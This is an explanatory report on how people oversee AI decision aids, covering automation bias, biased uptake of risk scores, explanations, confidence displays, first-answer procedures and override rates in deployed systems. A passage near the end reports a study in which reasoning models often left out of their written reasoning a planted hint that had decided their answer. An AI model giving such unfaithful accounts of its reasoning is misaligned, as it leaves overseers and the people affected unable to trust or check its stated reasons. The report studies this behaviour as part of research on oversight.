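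People and AI together tended to beat either alone when the people were stronger, but adding a person to a stronger AI tended to lower its performance. This agrees with the arithmetic of review, by which a reader must be more discerning to improve on a more accurate AI. The pooled experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since, so the AI may now be the stronger partner in more decisions. Peh and colleagues still described the overall pattern in much the same way in 2026.

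An average loss like this does not show how far it comes from readers accepting bad advice and how far from readers rejecting good advice, since both pull the combined score below the AI's own. On the effect of bad advice alone, Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier healthcare meta-analysis, in which wrong advice from decision-support systems raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. That effect is much smaller than the fall from 80% to 20% among the least experienced mammogram readers, partly because the mammogram study compared wrong advice with right advice.

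### Error rates, stakes and time

Experimenters need many AI errors in a short session, so they use systems that are wrong unusually often. The mammography system was wrong on 30% of the main set, and half of the advice to the cadets was wrong. If readers accept half of all wrong outputs, an AI with a 30% error rate will lead them into mistakes in 15% of cases, and one with a 1% error rate in only 0.5%. A deployer therefore can't assume that the overall mistake rate from an experiment will apply in its own office.

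The share of errors that readers accept may also differ outside the experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A reader who sees an error once a month may be worse at catching it than a volunteer who sees one every few minutes, so the experiments probably overstate how well human review catches errors.

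Low stakes could distort the results in either direction. The cadets earned only a little course credit, and no wrong answer in the medical experiments harmed a patient. Physicians might check more carefully when treating a real patient, but a real supervisor might also make them more reluctant to depart from the system's advice, as with the American physicians who feared that an override would mark them as overprescribers. In the Danish study, physicians who prescribed more antibiotics in the written cases worked in clinics that prescribed more to comparable patients. This supports the realism of the cases, but it is little evidence of how the same physicians would treat an AI tool they used every day.

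Most participants also used the AI for only minutes. The median cadet finished in 12 minutes and the median Danish physician in about 20. Over a year, a reader could learn that a system does badly on certain kinds of case, or could stop checking its outputs because it has been right for so long. A single session can't show which would happen. It also leaves out other people who could point out a mistake, such as a colleague at the next desk or a claimant who phones to say that the payslips are in the file.

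Finally, these experiments can only test tasks that have a right answer. Much professional work consists of choosing between defensible options. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that experienced analysts making such choices can follow an AI's arbitrary preference without doing anything a test would score as a mistake.

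## Experiments in which people read AI advice to suit their own views

Selective adherence can come from motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports the conclusion we prefer. People quickly accept evidence they like and search for faults in evidence they don't. A caseworker who already distrusts a claimant's group may welcome a fraud flag because it gives her a respectable reason to write in the file.

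In automation bias, by contrast, the caseworker lets the flag replace her own judgement. A deployer could counter this by giving her more time with each file and encouraging her to override the system when the payslips contradict it. The same encouragement could make a motivated caseworker's decisions less fair, because she would mostly override flags against people she already trusts. For a motivated caseworker, the deployer would do better to compare overrides between groups of claimants and ask for reasons both when she accepts a flag and when she rejects one.

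### Telling deference from selective use

Researchers can test whether people follow AI advice selectively or simply defer to it by giving everyone the same advice and varying the person it concerns, for example by changing a name that signals ethnicity. They can also record participants' views beforehand and check whether advice that matches those views has more effect. People who simply defer will follow the advice equally often whoever it concerns and whether or not it matches their views.

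Here too, the baseline comes from participants who get no advice. Suppose that caseworkers who see no flags suspend 40% of claimants from one group and 20% from another, although the files are otherwise identical, and that caseworkers who see flags suspend 60% and 40%. Those with flags agree with them more often for the first group, but the flags raise the suspension rate by 20 percentage points for both groups. The caseworkers would therefore be discriminating even without flags, and the flags would not change that. It would be selective adherence if the rates with flags were 70% and 30%, because the flags would then add 30 points for the first group and only 10 for the second.

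Even that result would not prove a motive. In the earlier benefits example, a flag raises the chance of fraud from 1% to 15%. If a caseworker believes that 5% of claims in one group are fraudulent, the same calculation gives a 49% chance for a flagged claim from that group. She has given every flag the same weight, so if the 5% is wrong, her mistake is in what she believed before she saw the flag. Accurate figures might correct her, whereas someone determined to suspend the claim would probably find another reason.

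### Dutch citizens and civil servants

The most direct tests in a government setting come from the Netherlands. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe the concern as people's inclination to adopt algorithmic advice when it matches their beliefs and stereotypes. They had already tested for this in experiments using hypothetical decisions about schoolteachers.

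In the first experiment, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, which the researchers took as evidence against automation bias. But this result doesn't rule out automation bias in the usual sense, because participants may have deferred too much to both the algorithm and the expert.

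The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated this comparison and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference, so algorithmic advice did not protect against the stereotype, but it was no worse than human advice. This comparison does not show how many participants would have decided against the minority teacher without any prediction, so ordinary discrimination may account for part of the result.

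The third experiment used the same design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They did not favour the algorithm either, and this time selective adherence did not appear. The sample was larger than the second experiment's, so a lack of participants probably doesn't explain this. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat suggest that civil servants may have become more alert to the danger after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The study ran shortly after the scandal. Their explanation is plausible, but no comparable civil servants had done the task before the scandal. The participants' training might explain the result just as well, or they might have been careful to look fair in a survey about a subject that was in the news.

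If the scandal did make civil servants more careful, knowing that they will have to answer for a decision might do the same. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed a follow-up to test this by telling some participants, before they decide, that they will be held accountable. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of how people respond to erroneous algorithmic scores, cites earlier research in which social accountability reduced automation bias.

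Accountability may be less effective against selective adherence, in which people follow AI advice when it suits their own views. A reader who expects to have to justify a decision has a reason to check the file, but also to cite whichever advice best supports the decision she prefers.

### Risk scores and race

Older American experiments show that a racial disparity can arise even when readers have no conclusion in mind. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 online participants read short profiles of real defendants, including their race. They estimated the chance that each of 25 defendants would be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score from a model that did not use race.

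When the score was higher than the average estimate of people who had not seen it, seeing the score moved estimates 68% of the way towards it for black defendants and 54% for white defendants (95% confidence interval for the difference, 2 to 25 percentage points). When the score was lower, it moved estimates about 60% of the way for both. The practical difference was small. Higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, and this difference was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged the estimates for each defendant.

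Participants also went above the score more often for black defendants (30% of estimates) than for white defendants (22%). Once Green and Chen controlled for the defendants' other characteristics, race was not significantly linked to going above the score. Participants were reacting to prior arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which were more common among the black defendants. The model's score already reflected these factors, so participants counted the same evidence twice, as the caseworker did with the irregular income. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar error among radiologists, who treated their own information and the AI's prediction as statistically independent.

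Even after the researchers controlled for criminal history, race still predicted how much a higher score raised the estimates, so double-counting does not fully explain the result. But they did not measure participants' racial attitudes, so the experiment cannot show that anyone used the score to support a prejudice.

A second experiment, in Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested five ways of presenting the score. In all five, higher scores raised participants' estimates more for black defendants than for white defendants, and the difference was significant in three. With the plain display, higher scores moved estimates 50% of the way to the score for black defendants and 12% for white defendants. When participants recorded their own estimate before seeing the score, this gap shrank from 38 percentage points to 7.

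Part of that improvement may come from how the researchers measured it. For people who had recorded an estimate, they measured movement from that estimate, and for everyone else, from the average of a separate group. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing final estimates directly with the score. On that measure, the racial gap fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6, so recording an estimate first probably did help. But telling participants the true outcome after each case made their estimates less accurate and widened this gap to 4.1 points.

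### Greek teachers and harsh grades

Readers may also scrutinise advice differently depending on whether it favours or harms the person affected. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review one piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four of five answers correct, which deserved an 8, while others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a human colleague or an AI grader. Each answer was labelled correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the right mark by counting.

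The main result concerns the "grading fairness gap", the researchers' term for the absolute difference between the teacher's mark and the correct one. It measures the error remaining in a single mark and doesn't compare groups of students. A teacher who left the harsh mark at 5 would have a gap of 3 points, and one who raised it to the correct 8 would have a gap of zero.

When the mark was too harsh, the average gap was 1.38 points under the human label and 1.58 under the AI label, a difference of about 14%. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics raised the difference to 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The reported 22% is this 0.30 as a share of the gap under the human label, and its interval runs from about 8% to 36%. Even when teachers believed an AI had made the three-point error, they removed nearly half of it on average.

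When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference (−0.11 points, interval −0.63 to 0.41), but the interval is too wide to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the two situations when they analyse them together, so the direction of the error seems to matter, though the experiment gives little indication of how much.

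Goulas and colleagues attribute the result largely to teachers seeing a harsh AI as competent. This explanation is weak because teachers rated the grader only after choosing a mark, and on average they rated the human as more able than the AI in both situations. The experiment also did not vary whether the mark agreed with the teacher's existing opinion of the student. If teachers were using the AI to justify a strictness they already favoured, one would expect a larger effect among strict graders, but the effect did not vary significantly with how leniently teachers marked a baseline exercise. The result therefore fits deference to strict machines better than motivated reasoning. Under either explanation, a mark that is too low harms the student.

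### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested prior preferences more directly and included a group that received no advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in the two countries add numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well at each task. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The "generic" models used both, among other details, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly.

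The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals which kinds of applicant they preferred. Afterwards, each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants, with a generic AI, a fair AI or no AI. Those with a generic AI were told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, in about 55% of choices, so the warning appears to have had little effect. Someone choosing at random between the two applicants would agree with the AI half the time. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Joint Research Centre's policy design team, therefore concluded that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The overseers still did not prevent discrimination when they used the generic AI.

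The fair AI reduced gender bias in the professionals' choices but not nationality bias. This may be because they had rated gender as the least important characteristic and so had little reason to resist advice that left it out. Nationality mattered more to them, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants from their own country. The fair AI did not use nationality, but the professionals could still see it on the screen.

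Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals in their study as overriding the fair AI to suit their own discriminatory preferences, but they also found that these preferences influenced choices as much without an AI as with one. This result is closer to the example in which a flag adds 20 points for both groups than to the one in which it adds 30 for one group and 10 for the other.

The design may have made preferences unusually persistent, since participants saw a table of their stated preferences before they chose. Payment for performance also gave them a reason to favour whoever seemed likely to score well, whether or not the prediction drew on gender. That incentive is realistic. In the follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.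 An employer that tells recruiters to watch for bias but rewards them only for performance should expect a similar response.

### What discretion does to a fair system

The evidence for selective adherence is suggestive but limited. The clearest positive result comes from Dutch survey participants, and it did not recur among civil servants. The hiring and lending experiment compared decisions made with and without AI advice, and did not find that the advice amplified personal preferences. There is stronger evidence that people still act on their own preferences after receiving AI advice, which can be enough to make outcomes unfair even when the system is fair.

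Suppose that the benefits office has 1,000 honest claimants in each of two groups, and that its system wrongly flags 50 in each. A provider that tested the system for equal false-positive rates would find no disparity. Caseworkers then review the flags and clear 30 of the honest claimants in the first group but only ten in the second. The office wrongly suspends 20 people in one group and 40 in the other. For each group,

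wrongful suspension rate = *f*(1 − *k*)

where *f* is the share of honest claimants the system flags and *k* is the share of those whom the reader clears. The provider's test measures only *f*.

Readers can also reduce a disparity in a system's errors. If the system wrongly flagged 4% of one group and 8% of another, caseworkers who cleared half of those wrongly flagged in the first group and three-quarters in the second would bring both rates down to 2%. Something like this happened in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), which tested a system that learned when to offer advice on defendants' risk. People using it had smaller racial gaps in false positives and false negatives than the algorithm alone, although they could see the defendants' race and the algorithm could not. They wrongly rated fewer black defendants as high-risk than the algorithm did, but they also missed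 more of the black defendants who went on to break the terms of their release.

Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that a risk score may also lead officials with discretion to give more weight to risk and less to other aims. A judge might then detain more people even while judging each person's risk correctly, and a test of the score's accuracy would not reveal the change.

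*k* depends on the readers, their instructions and what their employer rewards, so a provider can't measure it in advance for every office that buys its system. The deployer can measure it, but only if its records link overrides and outcomes to each claimant's group.

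## Experiments on whether explanations and other aids reduce misreading

If caseworkers clear too few wrongly flagged claimants, the deployer can show an explanation beside each flag, state how often the system is right, or require caseworkers to record their own view before they see the flag. Researchers have tested all three. Explanations have often made people more willing to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They have reduced over-reliance mainly when they made the answer much easier to check.

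### What appears beside the output

Suppose an 84-year-old woman arrives at a hospital short of breath. She has heart failure, but an AI system that reads chest X-rays reports pneumonia. Most of the very old patients in its training data had pneumonia, and the system has learned to recognise signs of age instead of signs of infection. Her physician might see any of these beside the diagnosis:

| Display | On the screen | How the physician may misread it | What it means |
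|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted image region | A coloured patch over the ribs and lung | The AI found an infection there | That part of the image affected the result, perhaps because thin bones indicate age |
| Feature weights | "Age: +0.4" | Her age makes pneumonia that much likelier | Her age raised the model's score |
| Similar past cases | Three X-rays of patients with pneumonia | Patients like her usually have pneumonia | The model finds these images similar, possibly because the patients were old |
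| Confidence figure | "92% confident" | The AI is wrong about only 8% of patients like her | The model's own estimate, which may be far too high for very old patients |
| Written reasons | "Shadowing in the lower lung suggests infection" | The AI saw a shadow and drew a conclusion from it | A plausible account, which may not describe what produced the result |

In most rows, the physician mistakes a fact about the model for a fact about the patient. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction for a rejected borrower. She may ask why the system refused her or why she is a bad risk, and the two questions can have different answers.

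Many of these displays come from a second algorithm that analyses the model from outside and can itself make mistakes. Martens and colleagues give the example of SHAP, a popular method for calculating feature weights. Its approximate version relies on random sampling, so two runs on the same case and model can produce different "important" features.

### Experiments that seemed to disagree

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people sorting real hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will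 raise their score, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong.

Bansal and colleagues therefore picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. Their 1,626 online participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer with a confidence figure. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a written argument for the logic questions. The AI improved people's accuracy in all three tasks, but adding explanations brought no significant further gain, because they often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Explanations by human experts did no better.

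Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI misjudged a review, highlighting the words behind its answer raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence figure. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI make obvious mistakes taught them to rely on it less.

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported a test with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Malcom and Smith describe the experiment for the university's medical centre in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Without help, the clinicians correctly diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure about 73% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heatmap showed which parts of the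 X-ray had influenced the model.

The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them, even though the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The 95% confidence interval for the heatmaps' benefit ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect. But even with a 7.2-point benefit, the clinicians would have been less accurate than with no AI at all.

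Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, got a more encouraging result from 731 people solving mazes. An AI suggested the correct exit, and some participants also saw its path highlighted on the maze. The highlighting made no notable difference on small and medium mazes, but on the largest (50 by 50 squares), people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Giving the path as written directions ("left, up, right") did not help on medium mazes. In general, over-reliance fell further when an explanation was easier to follow.

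### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues put the effort explanation of over-reliance in terms of costs and benefits. In a simplified version, a reader checks an output when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance, in the reader's opinion, that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *c* is the cost of the check.

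Suppose a system calculates claimants' incomes from their payslips, and a caseworker thinks it gets one case in ten wrong. A check would catch half of the errors, and each error she misses adds an hour to her work later. She can therefore expect a check to save her 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes per case. She will skip it if she needs ten minutes to find and add up the payslips, but she will do it if an explanation links each figure to a line on a payslip and cuts the job to one minute.

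But the explanation may also change her estimate of *p*. If a confidently worded explanation of the calculation persuades her that only one case in a hundred is wrong, a check is worth 18 seconds to her, and she will skip even the one-minute check.

Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out, and when the check exposes the error. This accounts for much of the difference between the experiments' results. The highlighted paths met both conditions on large mazes, because a wrong path always ran through a wall. The written arguments for the logic questions took effort to follow, and participants seldom used them as a check. When Bansal and colleagues analysed a sample of comments from all three tasks, they counted 17 people who had used explanations to check the AI's reasoning and 29 who had used them to read faster. The heatmaps revealed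 the biased model's fault only to clinicians who realised that bone density gives some indication of age but none of infection.

The account has some weaknesses. Neither Bansal nor Jabbour varied how much effort checking took, so applying the account to their results is partly hindsight. Mazes are also an unusually favourable test, because a clear path to an exit proves that the exit is right, whereas no list of feature weights can prove that a claimant committed fraud. The evidence on incentives is mixed. Larger rewards for accuracy reduced over-reliance in the maze tasks, but Beck and colleagues found no consistent effect of a bonus when people checked carbon-emission figures.

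Evidence from medical imaging gives little reason to expect heatmaps to do better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (about 16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Another tested three kinds of explanation on people without medical expertise and found that one did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, though high trust is no advantage when the AI is wrong.

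### Written reasons and source links

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied more on a chatbot's answers, including the wrong ones, when the chatbot also explained them. Clickable sources made people more likely to rely on right answers and less likely to rely on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when they noticed that the explanation contradicted itself.

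Both findings fit the idea that checking has to be easy. A link lets the reader quickly compare a claim with its source, and a close reader can spot a contradiction in the text itself. But a link can expose an error only if the reader opens it and the page addresses the claim. Many decisions also depend on questions that no page answers, such as whether a claimant's account of a cash payment is believable. If newer models' answers contain fewer contradictions than those of early 2025, readers will have lost one warning sign of the errors that remain.

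In a 2025 review of 35 studies on automation bias, published in *AI & Society*, Romeo and Conti similarly concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often don't make decisions more accurate. Highly technical or misleading explanations can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff who know little about AI. They recommend designing explanations that get readers to verify the output themselves.

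For a benefits office, this favours a flag that links to the relevant payslip over one that comes with a paragraph about irregular earnings. The paragraph may be easier to read, but the caseworker can't use it to check whether the system has added up the income correctly.

### Telling readers how reliable the system is

A deployer can also tell readers how often the system is right. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of doing this with 272 online participants, who looked at details of real Californians and guessed whether each earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant judged 40 people, and participants who had an AI's help received predictions that were right for 32 of the 40.

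| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after a statement that the AI was 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The prediction with the AI's confidence in each case | 82.5% |
| The prediction with the AI's accuracy overall and for similar people | 81.5% |

To calculate the AI's accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to predict where the AI would be wrong. This second model sorted people into groups, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about the relevant group.

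Participants who saw the AI's accuracy for similar people, or its confidence, scored significantly higher than participants without AI, but those who saw its overall accuracy did not. However, the researchers recruited the group without AI separately and randomised only the other four. Among those four, participants who saw the AI's accuracy for similar people scored 2.5 points higher than those who saw only the prediction. With groups this small, the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

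Participants' acceptance of the AI's advice is more informative than their scores. Stating the overall accuracy raised the odds that people accepted a prediction by about a third. The estimated increase was similar for right and wrong predictions, but statistically significant only for right ones. Guo and colleagues' framework would predict this, since a single accuracy figure contains no information about the individual case.

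Figures specific to each case did change which predictions people accepted. Of the AI's eight wrong predictions, four came with a figure below 80%, which was appropriately low, and four with a higher figure, which was misleading. Compared with showing only the prediction, low figures for the AI's accuracy on similar people cut the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by 45%, and high figures raised them by 88%. Low confidence figures cut the odds by 39%, and high ones nearly tripled them. The differences between the two kinds of figure were not significant.

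*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by the same four researchers and a colleague at Harbor UCLA Medical Center, presents these results to physicians. It describes the information about similar cases as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The 2025 results do not support that, because in those cases people with this information accepted more errors than people who saw only the prediction. They accepted somewhat fewer errors than people who saw a confidence figure, but that difference could have been due to chance.

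Applying the findings to medicine is risky for other reasons. The participants were members of the public judging incomes, and they learned after every answer whether they had been right. A physician may not find out for months, or ever. A hospital would also have to calculate accuracy for similar patients from its own records.

Deployers could instead warn readers about the system's weak spots. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* describes a 2023 experiment with 225 people and three classification tasks. Everyone who had an AI's help was told that it was 90% accurate, and some were also told about particular kinds of cases on which it did much worse. These descriptions could raise accuracy, both by helping people spot the AI's failures and by making them more willing to follow it elsewhere. To write such a description, the provider or deployer must know where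 the system fails, which an aggregate accuracy figure does not reveal.

### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing changes the procedure so that readers have to think before they accept the output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online participants. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

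Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photograph of a meal and choose a similar-tasting replacement. The AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals and missed it in the rest, although it was visible in the photograph. For the meals where the AI missed it, people working alone picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, but people who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately did so only 8% of the time. Cognitive forcing raised this to 27%, recovering less than half of the lost accuracy.

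Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference, with 57% correct compared with 56% for explanations alone. These figures imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with forcing. That loss of about 5 points on three-quarters of the meals largely cancelled the 19-point gain on the quarter where the AI was wrong. Forcing may still be worthwhile if missing the AI's errors does much more harm than rejecting its right answers. Otherwise it mainly slows the work.

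Participants also found the forcing versions more complex than plain explanations. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy demanding thinking gained significantly from forcing on the full task, which included choosing a replacement. An office that introduced forcing might therefore see the least improvement among the staff who most needed help.

The result looks less promising when an AI gets worse during use. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. All had learned that the AI was 96% accurate in validation tests, but it correctly classified 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants recorded their own answer before seeing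 the AI's and could then change it. The others saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so every wrong answer there matched the AI's. Asking participants to record their own view first did not protect them from the AI's mistakes. Those who had done so were right 52% of the time in the last block, compared with 65% for the others.

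The answers participants gave before seeing the AI's were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so tiredness is a poor explanation, and some participants must have changed right answers to wrong ones. But they had become less confident in those first answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

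The experiment is better evidence that recording a view first did not help than that it did harm. The 12.5-point gap between the groups in the last block has a standard error of about 7, so on its own it could be chance. The sound and picture in that block also came from different recordings, which was meant as a further sign of malfunction but makes it hard to say what caused the result. The blocks always came in the same order, and a real system might fail more slowly or only for certain patients. Although the paper calls all the participants physicians, 18 were final-year medical students. The participants also worked in a laboratory and could not examine the patient or look at other test results.

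Several differences might explain why forcing helped with meals but not with heart sounds. For example, someone who had already noticed rice in the photograph could see that the AI had missed it, whereas a physician who thought she had heard a murmur could only replay the same ambiguous recording. Giving a first view helps if the reader can then settle the disagreement or has good reason to trust her own judgement. Forcing also helped in other settings. Trainee teachers who judged before seeing misleading advice copied it less often, and Green and Chen's participants showed a smaller racial gap when they recorded an estimate first.

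Other ways of prompting reflection have little support so far. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians who had to judge whether to trust the AI in each case diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for those who did not have to. The experiment had only ten physicians in each group, so it could reliably detect only a large effect.

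Even if recording a reader's first answer doesn't improve accuracy, it lets a supervisor or court see what she thought before the AI influenced her. A deployer could also compare these answers with the AI's across thousands of cases and notice that disagreements were rising, which hardly any of the individual readers noticed. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and providers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction because they can monitor results across many patients.

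### Reasons that did not produce the output

A reader can often check whether a stated reason is true, but can seldom check whether the system's output was based on it. A faithful explanation describes what produced the output. Martens and colleagues describe an unfaithful one, in which a refused borrower is told that the problem was her employment stability, although the model does not use that information. They also describe an explanation that is accurate but selective. The lender tells a woman that she would have got a loan if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and asked for a much smaller amount, but does not mention that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man.

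For accountability, a persuasive explanation of this kind is worse than none. Without an explanation, the loan officer and anyone who later reads the file know that she has only a score. She must find grounds of her own or admit that she has none. If the screen gives "unstable employment" as the reason, she can copy it into the file, and her supervisor will see an ordinary reason for a refusal. The applicant may use her right to an explanation and then base her appeal on proving that her job is secure, while the real cause goes unchallenged. An auditor may find a plausible reason in every such file. Martens and colleagues call this an "illusion of accountability".

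A decision can be justified by good grounds, whatever happened inside the model. If a system reports that a claimant's income is above the legal limit and the caseworker confirms this from the payslips, she can justify stopping the payments even if something else triggered the flag. But this does not justify how the office chose whom to investigate. If the system flagged people because of their nationality and then found a genuine discrepancy in each file, every decision would look sound, but claimants of other nationalities with the same discrepancies would never be checked.

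Language models make this problem more pressing because they can write a convincing reason for almost any answer. Researchers can test whether the reasons are faithful by changing one detail and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

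Both models date from early 2025, and planting hints is an artificial test, so these rates may not apply to newer models or to casework. The tests do show that a model's step-by-step reasoning can leave out something that decided its answer. A deployer could run a similar test on its own system by resubmitting old claims with only the claimant's nationality changed. If the recommendation changes and the stated reasons never mention nationality, caseworkers should not copy those reasons into their files.

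A faithful explanation may still fail to help the person reading it. The Michigan heatmaps correctly showed that the biased model was responding to bone density, but clinicians followed the model anyway. A hospital that kept the heatmaps, however, could compare several dozen and see the same irrelevant area highlighted repeatedly in elderly patients.

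## What records of deployed systems show

Unlike a short experiment, a benefits office's records cover years of real decisions, which caseworkers made with claimants waiting and a supervisor nearby. The records can show how often caseworkers override the system, whether they override it less often as they get used to it, and sometimes what happened to the claimants afterwards.

An override rate is easy to misread, however. In the notation used earlier for review, *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that readers correct and *o* the share of its right answers that they overturn. Then

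override rate = *ao* + (1 − *a*)*c*

The share of outputs that caseworkers change doesn't by itself show how often the system is wrong, how many of its errors they catch, or how many correct outputs they change. Suppose they change 1% of outputs. If the system is right 99% of the time, they may be catching every error, but if it is right 70% of the time, they are missing at least 29 errors in 30.

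Outcomes would help settle the matter, but the decision often determines which outcomes anyone sees. An office that investigates only flagged claims doesn't learn which of the others were fraudulent. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail can't find out whether he would have come back for trial. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

### A low override rate in Poland

In 2014 the Polish government began using a scoring system in almost 350 job centres to decide what help unemployed people could get. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, the system used 24 pieces of information, eight from registration and the rest from an interview in which a clerk matched the person's answers to options on a list. It then placed each person in one of three profiles. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. The third profile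 covered about a third of everyone profiled, including many people with chronic illness, disability or addiction, and most job centres had little to offer this group.

Clerks could reject the computer's choice, but early statistics suggest they did so in just under 1% of cases. Most lacked time to consider the decision in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone questioned it later. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, adds that the rules made it hard to change a person's category.

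There is good evidence that the system was badly built, so the rate is less reassuring than it would be for a very accurate one. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the system relied on unreliable data, misapplied a psychometric model and defined its central variable incorrectly. Its designers had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to the results of their analyses. Poland's Supreme Audit Office judged the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and 44% of job centres told the government that profiling was useless in their daily work.

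Many clerks were therefore accepting the results of a tool that their own offices considered useless. This seems to reflect workload and institutional pressure, which Jovchevski and colleagues exclude from automation bias, more than misplaced trust. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, likewise argues that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology affect how well front-line staff can oversee it, and that research has focused too much on cognitive limits.

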